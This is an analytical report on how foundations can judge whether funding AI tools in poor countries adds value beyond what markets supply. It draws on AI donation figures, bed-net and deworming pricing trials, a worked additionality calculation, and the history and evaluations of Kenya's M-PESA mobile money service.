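# Where philanthropy can add value to AI adoption in poor countries

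## How AI reaches poor countries and who pays for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed human judgement, such as reading an X-ray, forecasting rain or answering a question in ordinary language. Firms sell it or give it away in poor countries, as they do in rich ones, and foundations and aid agencies pay for tools they believe firms will not supply. Foundations have recently promised large sums for AI, including some for clinics, schools and farms in poor countries, and must decide which tools to fund.

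The World Bank classifies countries by national income per person. Those below its high-income line, from Malawi to Brazil, are called low- and middle-income countries. Low-income countries are the poorest of these, and they differ a good deal from the rest when it comes to AI.

A language model learns from huge amounts of text, then answers questions and writes in ordinary language. ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI, is the best known, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic, is another. Predictive AI estimates one thing from data, as in a handheld device that screens people for tuberculosis. Anyone with a phone and a data plan can try a language model, because it comes as a general product. Developers have to build and test a separate predictive tool for each job, and the buyer is usually a clinic or a ministry. Some services combine the two, such as a chatbot that uses a rainfall forecast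 to answer a farmer's question about planting.

Provision is commercial when a firm expects to cover its costs from users, advertisers, governments or other paying customers. OpenAI's ChatGPT is commercial, even for people who use the free version. Provision is philanthropic when donors pay instead of users, as in Horizon1000, a Gates Foundation and OpenAI programme for African clinics. The same company can sell in one place and donate in another, so a funder has to ask who pays for a tool, regardless of who made it.

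### Who uses AI now

ChatGPT reached much of the developing world almost at once, and no donor had to pay for its spread. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The comparison somewhat overstates ChatGPT's speed, since it relied on phones and networks put in place during the internet's 20-year spread.

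Low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). They have roughly 8% of the world's people, so their use per person is at most about an eighth of the world average. Middle-income countries have about three quarters of the world's people and produced half of ChatGPT's traffic in its first months, so their use per person was around two thirds of the average. These are rough estimates, and within each group use varies widely between countries and between a capital and its villages. They also cover only ChatGPT, so they leave out people who use Meta's assistant inside WhatsApp or call an advice line that runs on a language model.

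Part of the gap comes from a lack of electricity, internet access, devices and skills. The World Bank estimates that 2.2 billion people are offline, and many more cannot afford a device or data, or lack the skills to use them. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity and more than two thirds have no dependable internet (World Bank, 2026). The bank and its partners aim to bring power to 300 million people in the region by 2030, which implies at least that many lacked it when the programme began. A free chatbot is of no direct use to any of these people. AI can reach them only through a nurse, teacher or adviser who has a working device, or through a tool that needs very little power and bandwidth.

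### "Adopt, adapt, advance" and small AI

The World Bank's advice to governments takes the form of three steps, each needing more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before.

The World Bank thinks developing countries should start by adopting AI tools that already exist. It expects the largest benefits from adapting those tools to local languages, data, institutions and users. A tool trained on rich-country data may recommend things that do not fit local norms, and a farmer who cannot read, or cannot afford a smartphone, needs advice by voice call on a basic phone. Advancing AI means building the most advanced models at home, which requires chips, data centres and researchers. The bank considers this unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future. A few companies in a few countries control those models. That leaves everyone else dependent on them, but it also means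 that a country can customise a model without first spending billions to create one.

The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for low-cost tools that work on everyday devices where electricity, computing power and internet access are scarce. Its examples are tools that let farmers diagnose crop pests from photos on basic smartphones, handheld tuberculosis screening that does not need constant broadband, and lightweight AI tutors, which the bank credits with learning gains comparable to an extra year of school. The claim about tutors calls for some caution because it comes from a short brief that promotes the bank's own programme.

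The World Bank reports that AI has already produced many visible gains in public services. These come largely from predictive AI, such as weather forecasts for farmers in places with few agricultural experts. Language models set off the current interest in AI, but older predictive tools have produced more results so far. The bank also says that governments and firms have started many pilots without knowing which ones work.

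The World Bank estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% it expects in high-income countries. Others argue that poor countries will gain much less than rich ones. The bank itself expects the effect on growth to come slowly without reliable power, good schools, capable institutions and local data.

The bank addresses all of this to governments, and it also wants them to use their purchasing power to test, buy and expand tools for health care, education and agricultural extension (advice to farmers on crops and methods). When a health ministry pays for a screening tool, a firm may supply it without charity. A grant for the same tool may cover a shortfall in the ministry's budget, or it may replace money the ministry would have spent.

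### The money from foundations

Donor funding was small until 2026. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated "very roughly" that philanthropies and official aid agencies had committed $302 million since 2017 to socially useful AI in low- and middle-income countries, or about $33 million a year. It did the research for Coefficient Giving, a large US funder, between November 2025 and January 2026. Its researchers were unsure whether the total would rise or fall. They thought official aid would probably fall over the following five years, but that commitments from technology companies might more than offset the drop, perhaps massively.

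In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. That is about $500 million a year, some fifteen times the yearly average in the Rethink Priorities estimate. The foundation's rough division of the money appears in allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026):

| Area | Share of $1 billion | Purpose |
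|---|---|---|
| Education | 40% | AI tutoring and teaching tools, for US classrooms and abroad |
| Health | 40% | Diagnostics, software that advises health workers on patients, maternal and newborn care, discovery of drugs and vaccines |
| Agriculture | 10% | Advice to smallholder farmers that fits their soil, weather and crops |
| Digital foundations | 10% | Shared inputs, including datasets in languages that AI tools do not yet understand |

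The fifteenfold comparison is therefore too generous. Some of the education money will stay in the United States, and a new vaccine may do great good in poor countries without giving anyone there an AI tool. The Gates Foundation's *AI for Equity* page also lists Horizon1000 and a $200 million partnership with Anthropic, but adding either to the $1 billion could count the same money twice.

Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, expects the figure to rise, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026). AI is still a modest part of the foundation's work. *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming* (Vota, 2026) notes that in January its board approved spending of $9 billion a year. In an interview reported in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (Pollard, 2026), Suzman called the foundation's AI spending a "tiny proportion" of what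 technology giants spend on commercial products. Donors cannot match that spending, and a grant that merely adds to it will change very little.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, is far richer than the Gates Foundation but has so far given away far less. Its holdings were valued at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, roughly one dollar for every 4,000 it held. The ratio is a little unfair because the foundation started the year with only $14 million on hand and gained its present stake when OpenAI restructured in the autumn.

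The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since picked up. In August Vota reported that it planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*, a Chinese news brief. US law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets each year, but the rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation. If it did, Vota calculated, the foundation would have to distribute about $11 billion a year, based on a stake then worth about $220 billion.

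Little of this money is known to go to poor countries. The foundation's first fund for community groups gave $40.5 million to 208 organisations, all of them American, which appears to account for nearly all of its 2025 grants. The next round gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, again all in the United States (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The foundation's wider priorities include reducing the harms of AI and disease research, which could benefit poor countries a great deal. The clearest exception on OpenAI's side is the $50 million it committed with the Gates Foundation for the work in Rwandan clinics, which Pollard reports will soon extend to other African countries.

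Anthropic's promises are larger and less settled. The company went public in November 2026, and its seven cofounders have pledged 80% of their personal holdings. Those pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price, slightly more than the $106 billion Vota had estimated in August. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) pointed out that the company's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided how much to give, when, or to whom, and they may have to wait up to a year before they can sell most of their shares.

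In addition to the founders' pledge, Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that has no timetable for spending. Employees have also pledged perhaps $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion more at a price of $95 a share. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, Canelakes adds, and shares that go into donor-advised funds (charitable accounts with no yearly payout requirement) may take even longer to reach a working charity. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the combined commitments at roughly 20% of its shares.

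The wealth is in stock, so its value moves with the market. The estimated worth of the fund, the staff pledges and the match fell by $12 billion between the first day of trading and the following Monday. How the money will be used is also undecided. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct distributions to specific populations as possible uses, and its one worked example is the effect of AI on workers. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) explains that many of the founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours causes such as AI safety and global health. Donors with that outlook may well send money to poor countries, but they may prefer to fund bed nets rather than AI tools. A charity that budgets around this wealth is relying on money that nobody has yet promised to it.

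### Cuts in government aid

Governments are cutting aid while the new foundations grow. Pollard reports that the United States has cut its international aid and disrupted its global AIDS programme, which has impeded prevention and treatment in dozens of countries. Pollard also reports that the Gates Foundation projected child deaths would rise in 2025 for the first time this century. Suzman told Bishop that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have taken out of global health.

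The admission is more credible because he is asking others to invest in AI. The figures support him, since the foundation's AI money for health comes to about $200 million a year, while the aid cuts are in the billions. Aid also buys drugs, test kits and salaries, and a better diagnosis is worth little in a clinic that has run out of the medicine. A grant-maker who treats an AI tool as a replacement for lost aid will probably be disappointed. Grant-makers need to compare the tool's benefits with those of everything else the clinic now lacks.

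### What a funder has to find out

Bill Gates makes the general case for philanthropy in the foundation's September announcement: "Left to the market alone, the most capable tools will be built first" for those most able to pay. That is plausible, but its importance depends on how long others have to wait, since a one-year delay would hardly matter while a ten-year delay would matter a great deal. Firms also built ChatGPT with paying customers in mind, and half its traffic was coming from middle-income countries within six months.

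A shopkeeper in São Paulo with a smartphone can use a chatbot without a foundation's help. A voice service is much less likely to appear unaided for farmers who own basic phones, speak a language with little written text and have almost no cash. Rethink Priorities counts users' inability to pay among the main barriers to AI tools in such countries. Most proposals that funders receive fall between these two cases, so funders need to estimate additionality, which is the part of a result that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the grant. For each tool, this means asking whether it would reach poor users anyway, and how long they would have to wait.

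## Testing whether a market would supply the tool without a grant

Firms supply most useful products without help from donors. If enough people will pay more for a tool than it costs to provide, a firm can profit from it, and a grant mostly saves that firm money. A funder therefore needs a specific reason to think the market will fail to supply the tool or supply it late.

### Why firms may not supply a useful tool

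Some products are hard to charge for because the supplier cannot stop people who haven't paid from using them. Economists call such a product a public good if many people can also use it at once. Suppose a firm records and transcribes 1,000 hours of speech in a language that AI tools handle badly, then publishes the recordings. Every rival can train on them for free, so the firm bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit. It will probably record too little or keep the recordings to itself. The owner of a chatbot with a login, by contrast, can shut out anyone who hasn't paid. The funder should ask whether the supplier could charge for access and whether it plans to. An applicant that intends to sell its dataset needs a different justification for the grant.

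Buyers also tend to ignore benefits to other people, which economists call externalities. A bed net treated with insecticide kills mosquitoes that would otherwise bite the neighbours. Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, cite a trial in western Kenya in which households within 300 metres of villages with free nets gained as much as households in those villages. A family deciding whether to buy a net has little reason to count the benefit to its neighbours, so too few families buy one.

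The textbook remedy is a subsidy equal to the benefit to others. Cohen and Dupas adjust it for waste, because some people will take a cheap net and never use it. In their model, the right subsidy is the benefit to others from each net in use, multiplied by the share of the extra nets that people hang up. If a hanging net is worth $4 to the neighbours and people hang three of every four extra nets, the subsidy should be $3. The same reasoning applies to AI tools. Software that finds tuberculosis early helps protect people the patient might otherwise infect, while an app that helps a shopkeeper keep accounts mainly benefits the shopkeeper. A funder should ask who gains besides the user, and how many of the people who receive the tool will use it.

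A market failure is harder to spot when buyers cannot judge quality. In Uganda, people with a fever often diagnose themselves with malaria and buy drugs from a local shop. Many do not have malaria, so a patient may recover after taking a fake drug or stay ill after taking a real one. Shops can therefore sell bad drugs without losing much of their reputation. In *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?*, Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied what happened when the nonprofit Living Goods began selling genuine malaria drugs in randomly chosen villages, typically at 20 to 30% below local prices. About nine months later, the share of existing shops selling fakes was less than half that in the other villages, the shops' prices were about 16% lower, and households used roughly 30% more of the drugs.

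Medical advice from a chatbot is similarly hard to judge, since many sick children would recover whatever the chatbot told their parents. The funder should ask whether users could tell a good tool from a bad one after a few months. If they could not, paying for independent tests and publishing the results may do more good than paying for another tool.

Poverty is a separate problem, because willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for a product, depends on cash as well as need. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, gives two examples in *The impact of price on take-up and use of preventive health products* (2018). Ugandan households with two weeks' notice of a sale would pay an average of $2.34 of their own money for a bed net, but more than twice as much when researchers had first given them enough cash to buy one. In India, 52% of households bought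 at least one full-price net when they could use a loan. Five years later, only 11% bought a subsidised net when they had to pay cash on the spot.

A funder should compare the yearly cost of serving a user with what that user can afford to pay. It should also check whether users could cover the cost if they paid in instalments or after the harvest, or whether a ministry or a crop buyer would pay instead. Users' payments may fall well short of the cost of farm advice by phone, for example.

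Poverty also affects which products firms build. Katya Klinova, who leads work on AI for humanitarian and development purposes at the United Nations innovation lab Global Pulse, points out that drug companies have long neglected diseases found mainly in poor countries. Companies with an AI system that could discover drugs might neglect those diseases for the same reason. Klinova expects some useful AI tools to remain unprofitable, or much less profitable than products for rich countries. A less profitable tool could cover its costs and still go unbuilt for years, because the engineers who might build it have better-paid work. The simplest check is to ask the firms that could build the tool why they have not.

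Finally, the first firm in a market often pays for work that its rivals then benefit from for free. It has to find out whether farmers will talk to a machine, persuade a regulator to approve a new kind of device, and train the first clinic staff to use it. Competitors can copy whatever works, but if nothing works, the first firm bears the whole loss. Supporters of the British aid grant to M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, often make this argument.

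An experiment with a new long-lasting bed net shows how one seller's early discounts can help its competitors. Dupas (2014), in *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, reports that 23 Kenyan shops refused to stock the net at wholesale prices above $1.50 because they feared nobody would buy it. She gave 1,120 households vouchers for the net at randomly assigned prices from zero to $3.80. A year later, she offered households in four of the six study areas another net at $2.30. Those whose first price had been 75 cents or less were 7.2 percentage points more likely to buy than the others, an increase of about half, apparently because they had learned that the net was good. A shop that offered the early discounts itself would have shared the later sales with every other shop.

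When an applicant makes the first-firm argument, the funder should list the costs that a second firm could skip. It should then ask whether a patent, a brand or an exclusive contract would let the first firm recover them. If not, a single grant may be enough, provided the firm has to publish what it learns, including its failures.

### Charging poor people for nets and deworming pills

Many aid programmes charge users a small part of the cost, in the belief that people who pay will value the product and use it. Cohen and Dupas tested this with bed nets at 20 prenatal clinics in western Kenya in 2007. They randomly assigned clinics to give nets away, sell them at one of three prices, or serve as a comparison group with no nets from the programme. Even at the highest price, 40 shillings (about 60 cents), the nets were 90% subsidised.

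Kremer and Miguel (2007), in *The Illusion of Sustainability*, studied deworming pills in the same part of Kenya. A Dutch charity had treated children free at 50 primary schools for two or three years. In 2001 it began charging families at 25 of those schools, chosen at random, and kept treatment free at the rest. The fee averaged just over 30 cents a child, about a fifth of the cost.

| Product | Price | Take-up |
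|---|---|---|
| Bed net | Free | 99% |
| Bed net | $0.15 | 92% |
| Bed net | $0.30 | 82% |
| Bed net | $0.60 | about 40% |
| Deworming, per child | Free | 75% |
| Deworming, per child | about $0.30 | 19% |

A fall in take-up would matter less if the fee had put off only people who would have wasted the product. Cohen and Dupas sent staff to the homes of 226 women some weeks after they got their nets. About 62% of the women were using them, and those who had paid were not consistently more likely to do so. Overall, 65% of women at the free clinics were using a net from the programme, against 15% at the clinics that charged 60 cents. The women who paid were also no more likely than other women in the area to be anaemic, a common sign of repeated malaria.

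The researchers also tested whether paying itself makes people take a product more seriously. On some days, after women had put their money on the counter, the researchers held a surprise lottery for a further discount. These women had all been willing to pay the posted price, but some ended up paying less or nothing. The amount they paid made no detectable difference to whether they used the net. But few women bought at the higher prices, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

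Giving nets away costs the donor more per net than charging for them. Cohen and Dupas estimated the cost per child's life saved under nine sets of assumptions about how nets protect users and neighbours. The estimates ranged from $200 to $662 with free nets and from $175 to $678 with nets sold at 60 cents, so charging reduced the cost per life saved little or not at all. Under every set of assumptions, free nets saved more than twice as many lives as nets sold at that price.

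The deworming fee saved little money too. Kremer and Miguel calculated that it cut the public cost per treated child only from $1.48 to $1.37, because the charity had to spread the fixed cost of visiting a school over far fewer children. Families with sicker children were no more likely to pay than other families. Lessons on avoiding worms, which cost at least 44 cents a pupil each year, had no effect on whether children wore shoes, kept clean or stayed out of infected water.

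Fees cut take-up sharply in both studies, but probably for different reasons. Cohen and Dupas think many women wanted a net but lacked the cash. Kremer and Miguel think most families placed little value on the pills, since about three quarters of the benefit went to other people through reduced infection. Parents who knew more families from schools treated early were less likely to accept the pills for their own children and more likely to call them ineffective. Experience with bed nets had the opposite effect. A funder who sees poor users refuse a small fee cannot tell from the refusal alone whether they lack money or interest. Letting some of them use the tool free for a few months, and watching whether they keep using it, would help show which.

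A newer J-PAL summary of seventeen studies recommends free supply for preventive products that every household needs and suggests free vouchers for products that only some households need. According to J-PAL's earlier review, requiring people in Kenya to redeem a voucher for free chlorine screened out 88% of the households that would have accepted it but not treated their water with it. The number of households that did treat their water stayed the same. This small effort deterred non-users without shutting out the poor, and an AI service could similarly ask people to register or make a short call instead of charging them.

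### The case for leaving supply to the market

People who favour markets argue that willingness to pay shows how much someone values a tool. Buyers have to give up something else they could have bought, whereas someone who praises a free app in a survey gives up nothing. The economist William Easterly, a prominent critic of foreign aid, argued that selling bed nets for 50 cents through clinics "gets the nets to those who both value them and need them". Sales also guide the supplier, because a firm that loses customers has to improve its product or close, and its investors can then put their money into something people want more.

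A charity faces much less of this pressure. Kremer and Miguel favour subsidies, but they accept that aid agencies do not answer to the people they serve through either elections or sales. Agencies compete for donors' money, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. A grant can therefore fund an unwanted tool for as long as the donor likes the reports. This is a serious worry for AI because many AI pilots are still unproven.

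Free supply can also take customers from firms. Tanzania ran a national scheme that subsidised mosquito nets sold through shops, and later added a campaign that gave nets away. *Does Free Distribution of Mosquito Nets Affect Subsidized Net Sales?* (Gingrich, Hanson and colleagues, 2014) found that sales under the scheme fell 34% below normal immediately after the campaign, and that the shortfall reached 347,000 nets over six months. Earlier trials had suggested that sales would hold steady, and Gingrich and colleagues suspect that a national campaign has effects that small trials miss.

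Other researchers were less worried about Tanzania. *Mass Distribution of Free Insecticide-Treated Nets* (2014) used data from the subsidy scheme and concluded that the giveaways did not interfere with it. An earlier study by Khatib and colleagues found that free nets "only temporarily suppressed the net market" (quoted in Brieger, *Alternative ITN distribution strategies*, 2008). But even a temporary drop can ruin a small shop. A free AI service might do more lasting damage to a local start-up, because it can keep the same users indefinitely, whereas nets wear out. Before giving a grant, a funder should find out whether anyone local already sells something similar.

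Giving a product away may also make people less willing to pay for it later. Fischer, Karlan and colleagues (2019), in *Short-term subsidies and seller type*, sent sellers door to door in 120 Ugandan villages with a painkiller, a deworming drug and a treatment for childhood diarrhoea. In half the villages, the sellers gave the products away. Ten weeks later a different firm sold the same products door to door, and purchases were 5 to 12 percentage points lower where people had first received them free. The researchers could not rule out that some of those people had liked the products and bought more elsewhere. When they also counted households that the first sellers had missed, the effect was statistically clear only for the three products combined. The result still conflicts with the later bed-net purchases in Kenya, so a funder cannot assume that a free trial will create paying customers.

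The trials seriously weaken the claim that small fees direct cheap preventive goods to the people who need them, but they are a poor guide to many other products. Cohen and Dupas did not measure how free nets affected shops, and they warn that years of advertising had already taught Kenyans what nets were for. They also discuss a Zambian trial in which households that paid more for a water disinfectant were more likely to report using it. Most AI tools are unfamiliar. Many also mainly benefit the user, so much of the argument for free nets does not apply to them.

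Medical trials had shown that bed nets save lives before anyone tested different prices, so low sales were plainly a problem to solve. Nobody has comparable evidence for most AI tools, so people who refuse to pay for an untested chatbot may be right that it isn't worth buying.

### Calculating what a grant adds

Additionality can be written as a simple calculation:

**Additional benefit = yearly benefit × chance that the grant is decisive × years by which it brings supply forward**

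The yearly benefit is what users and others gain from the tool, minus its running costs. It should count only people who would use the tool at the price charged. A fee that put off 60% of users, as the 60-cent price did with nets, would cut the benefit by about the same proportion.

A grant is decisive if the tool would not go ahead now without it. To estimate how likely that is, a funder can ask which other donors and investors have seen the proposal, why they declined, and whether the applicant would start anyway on a smaller scale. If another donor would have paid, the grant frees that donor's money for something else.

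The number of years depends on when somebody else would have supplied the tool. The best clue comes from places without a grant. *The economics of social marketing* compared two Tanzanian districts that had a donor-backed programme to promote bed nets with an area that did not. The supply of nets also improved in the area without the programme, though by less, so crediting the programme with all of the improvement in its districts would have overstated its effect.

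Suppose, using invented numbers, that a charity asks for $600,000 to build a voice service that advises 100,000 farmers. After running costs, the farmers gain $5 each a year, or $500,000 a year in total. Without a grant, a firm would reach the same farmers in five years, so the charity multiplies $500,000 by five and claims a benefit of $2.5 million. The funder thinks its grant has only a 40% chance of being decisive, so it expects an additional benefit of $1 million, or about $1.67 for each dollar granted. Whether that is good enough depends on what else the funder could do with the money.

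Now suppose a free general chatbot reaches the same farmers after two years and helps them just as much. The grant then brings supply forward by two years instead of five, and the additional benefit falls to $400,000, which is less than the grant. To break even, the funder would have to be at least 60% sure that its money was decisive, compared with 24% without the chatbot.

The chatbot might be only a partial substitute. If it provides 60% of the benefit, the charity's service still adds $200,000 a year in the remaining three years:

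| Alternative to the charity's service | Benefit if the grant is decisive | Expected additional benefit | Per dollar granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's service after five years | $2.5 million | $1 million | $1.67 |
| An equally good free chatbot after two years | $1 million | $400,000 | $0.67 |
| A free chatbot 60% as good after two years, then a firm's service after five | $1.6 million | $640,000 | $1.07 |

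The result therefore depends heavily on how soon the chatbot arrives and how well it works for these users. ChatGPT spread so fast in middle-income countries that two years may be too long for a tool aimed at city dwellers with smartphones, though two years may be far too short for farmers with basic phones in the poorest countries.

The tools a market supplies may also work less well in poor countries than tools built for them. *Technology for Development* (Björkegren and Blumenstock, 2023) describes a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone that its developers adapted to the local curriculum and poor internet connections. AI systems made for rich countries might suggest lessons that need digital whiteboards. But general chatbots have improved a great deal since 2023, and many can now adjust their advice if a teacher says what the classroom has. A funder can cheaply test whether a gap remains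 by putting a few hundred real questions from the intended users, in their own language, to the best free chatbot and asking local experts to compare its answers with those of the applicant's tool. If the grant runs for several years, the funder should repeat the test before each payment.

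## What mobile money shows about grants to firms

M-PESA lets people in Kenya keep money on a basic mobile phone and send it to others by text message, without a bank account. British aid helped pay for its development. Supporters of grants to firms often cite M-PESA because a company now runs it at a profit and almost every Kenyan household uses mobile money. A funder who hopes to repeat this success with AI needs to know how much of it came from the grant and how much from conditions in Kenya.

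### How M-PESA began

The fullest account of M-PESA comes from two people who built it for Vodafone, the British phone company behind Kenya's largest network, Safaricom. Hughes and Lonie (2007) explain in *M-PESA* that Vodafone made projects compete for new-product money on expected returns, and a payment service for poor people in a small market would normally lose. The research and development department was not an alternative source of money, because it concentrated on new technology and M-PESA would run on ordinary text messages.

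Nick Hughes, the executive who started the project, found a source of funding at a summit in Johannesburg, where he met an official who controlled a £15 million fund at the Department for International Development (DFID), then Britain's aid department. The fund paid half the cost of projects that widened access to financial services, and firms competed for the money. Hughes applied in 2003 with few details, mainly proposing to find out what customers needed. DFID's *Talking technology with my mum* (2013) puts the contributions at £910,000 from the department and £990,000 from Vodafone, which could count staff time towards its share.

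Susie Lonie, who ran the project in Kenya, arrived in February 2005. The team had decided to use M-PESA to let people repay small business loans by phone. Borrowers from Faulu Kenya, a microfinance lender, had been meeting every week in groups of about 20 and giving their cash to a treasurer, who took it to a bank with other members as bodyguards. The trial began that October with eight shops and nearly 500 borrowers. Hughes and Lonie had planned a pilot of several months, but it took almost two years.

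Borrowers liked the service, but it worked badly for Faulu. Its clerks printed out the electronic payment records and typed them into the lender's own system, and borrowers began to skip the weekly meetings that Faulu valued. The team also noticed odd patterns in the transactions and sent researchers to ask about them. Some businesses were keeping their money in M-PESA overnight for safety. Travellers deposited cash at one end of a journey and withdrew it at the other, to avoid carrying it. One woman sent her husband the bus fare home after he was robbed.

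Safaricom dropped the loans and built the national service around a simpler offer, "Send Money Home". When it launched in March 2007, customers could deposit and withdraw cash, send money to another person, and buy airtime. More than 20,000 people registered in the first month, well above the target, and 1.2 million joined within a year, according to UKCDR's *Supporting Technological Innovation to Improve Financial Inclusion*.

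### Agents, the central bank and Safaricom's size

M-PESA depends on agents, usually shopkeepers who already sell airtime or groceries. A worker in Nairobi gives an agent 1,000 shillings in cash, and the agent transfers 1,000 shillings of electronic money to the worker's phone. The worker sends it to his mother by text message. She transfers it to an agent near her village and receives cash. Safaricom charges a fee.

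Each agent therefore has to keep both cash and electronic money on hand. City agents tend to run out of electronic money because many people there send money home, while village agents tend to run out of cash. After the pilot, the team built a tool that let a dealer with several shops move electronic money between them.

*Mobile Money* (Suri, Aker and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average distance to the nearest mobile money agent in Kenya fell from 4.9 km in 2007 to 1.4 km in 2015, when the nearest bank branch was still 6 km away. The average transfer in 2008 travelled 200 km and cost the sender about 35 cents, compared with about $5 for a bus ride over the same distance.

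Kenya's central bank could have stopped the service, since neither Vodafone nor Safaricom had a banking licence and the country had no clear rules for electronic money. It took little interest in the pilot, which was too small to be risky. Before the national launch it asked for demonstrations, documents and a formal legal opinion, then confirmed that it had no objection, and Safaricom launched ten days later. The companies had made it easier for the central bank to agree by keeping customers' cash in trust at a commercial bank, in an amount that exactly matched the electronic money.

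Safaricom's size probably helped too. A payment service is more useful when more of the sender's relatives and suppliers use it, and for years most mobile-money users could not easily pay someone on a rival network. A dominant firm can also spread the cost of recruiting rural agents over more customers. Research by Brunnermeier, Limodio and Spadavecchia, discussed in VoxDev's *Mobile money markets and financial inclusion in Africa* (2024), found that connecting rival networks in African countries lowered fees but reduced network coverage, especially in rural and poor districts. Safaricom's near-monopoly in Kenya may therefore have raised prices but brought the service to more villages.

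### Did M-PESA reduce poverty?

The best-known estimate comes from *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016), which followed Kenyan households from 2008 to 2014. Mobile money users were richer and better educated than non-users from the start, so Suri and Jack compared households that gained many agents within 1 km between 2008 and 2010 with households in the same area that gained few. They argue that Safaricom was approving agents so fast in those years that where the agents opened had little to do with how local people were faring.

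Each extra mobile money agent was associated with about 1.2% higher consumption per person in 2014, and about 3.1% higher in households headed by women. Households headed by women that gained six agents consumed roughly 18.5% more than those that gained none. Their rate of extreme poverty (living on less than $1.25 a day) was 9 percentage points lower; the sample average was 43%. Suri and Jack apply their results to the whole country and estimate that mobile money lifted at least 194,000 households, 2% of the total, out of extreme poverty. They also estimate that 185,000 women moved into business or retail as their main work. Women may have gained more because they could now receive money directly, or because they previously had fewer choices.

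Paul Gubbins, who analyses data for governments and nonprofits, gives the most useful criticism in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* (2017). He points out that nearly two thirds of the households in the first survey were urban, more than double the national share. Almost all of them already had an agent nearby, so the study measures the effect of having more agents and is weak evidence about the effect of having M-PESA at all. When Suri and Jack looked at how much each household's consumption had grown since 2008, they found no overall effect. Households headed by women still gained, but by less than half as much as in the main comparison, and households headed by men seem to have lost slightly. Gubbins suggests that men may have been sending money to women, which would help some very poor families without making Kenya much richer.

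The harshest critics, Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), object in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* that the study has no control group and that agents probably chose to open in places that were already prospering. The first objection is wrong, because households that gained few agents served as the comparison. The second is more serious, though Suri and Jack had tried to answer it in advance. They left out agents who opened after 2010, when the choice of location may have become more strategic, and used another survey to show that places which later gained many agents had not been better off before M-PESA. But that survey covered rural households, while most of their own first sample was urban.

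Bateman and colleagues also argue that many new businesses fail, and that the survivors take customers from existing shops. Failures should show up in the 2014 figures, since a family whose stall had closed would have had less to spend. Lost customers are a bigger problem for the estimate. If a woman near an agent opens a stall and takes trade from a neighbour farther from the agent, both her gain and the neighbour's loss increase the estimated benefit of agents. The critics are also right that the study did not measure debt, although M-PESA had made borrowing by phone much easier by 2014.

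More than a third of the original households outside Nairobi had dropped out by 2014. Suri and Jack found similar results for consumption and poverty when they repeated the analysis in villages where fewer had left. The size of the effect is still a reason for doubt. Kaufman (2016), in *Estimating the value of mobile money*, first read the 1.2% as the effect of having M-PESA at all. Suri replied that it was the effect of one additional agent. Since the average household had about nine agents nearby, Kaufman estimated that full access might have raised consumption by about 20%, and asked whether that was plausible. He was about to join a mobile-money start-up, so he had no obvious reason to be sceptical.

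The figure of 194,000 households is therefore best treated as one uncertain estimate. The evidence that M-PESA helped people through bad times is firmer. An earlier study by the same two economists found that when a household suffered a shock such as illness or a failed harvest, consumption fell by about 7% among non-users and hardly at all among users, who received more money from friends and relatives. Alinaghi (2019), in *Risk sharing and transaction costs*, independently rewrote the analysis and confirmed the main findings. The Gates Foundation helped to fund both the original research and that check. Bateman and colleagues find the foundation's funding suspicious but offer no evidence that it changed the results.

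### Effects in other countries

Trials elsewhere support the finding about bad times, and they can better isolate the effect of mobile money's arrival because researchers chose the places or people at random. Batista and Vicente's *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?* (2023) studied its introduction in villages in Mozambique that had never had it. Households there coped better with floods and family crises. The Gates Foundation's *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poverty* (2021) reports a 44% difference in spending after a flood.

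The same villages also sent more people away to work. The share of households that farmed fell from 94% to 89%, and investment in farming fell by 28%. Families apparently judged that a relative in town who could send money home quickly would protect them better than another field. In a separate Mozambican trial described by Suri and colleagues, farmers earned interest on mobile savings between harvest and planting, and their use of fertiliser rose by more than 30 percentage points. Mobile money can evidently reduce or increase investment in farming, depending on what a family can do with its savings.

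In Bangladesh, researchers gave families and their relatives who had migrated to the city a 30-to-45-minute lesson on using bKash, a mobile money service. The share who used it rose from about 20% to about 70%, migrants sent home 26% more, and their families' daily spending rose 7.5%. But the migrants were worse off in some ways, with worse health and, for women, longer working hours. In parts of northern Uganda far from a bank, new mobile money agents reduced the share of households short of food from 63% to 47%.

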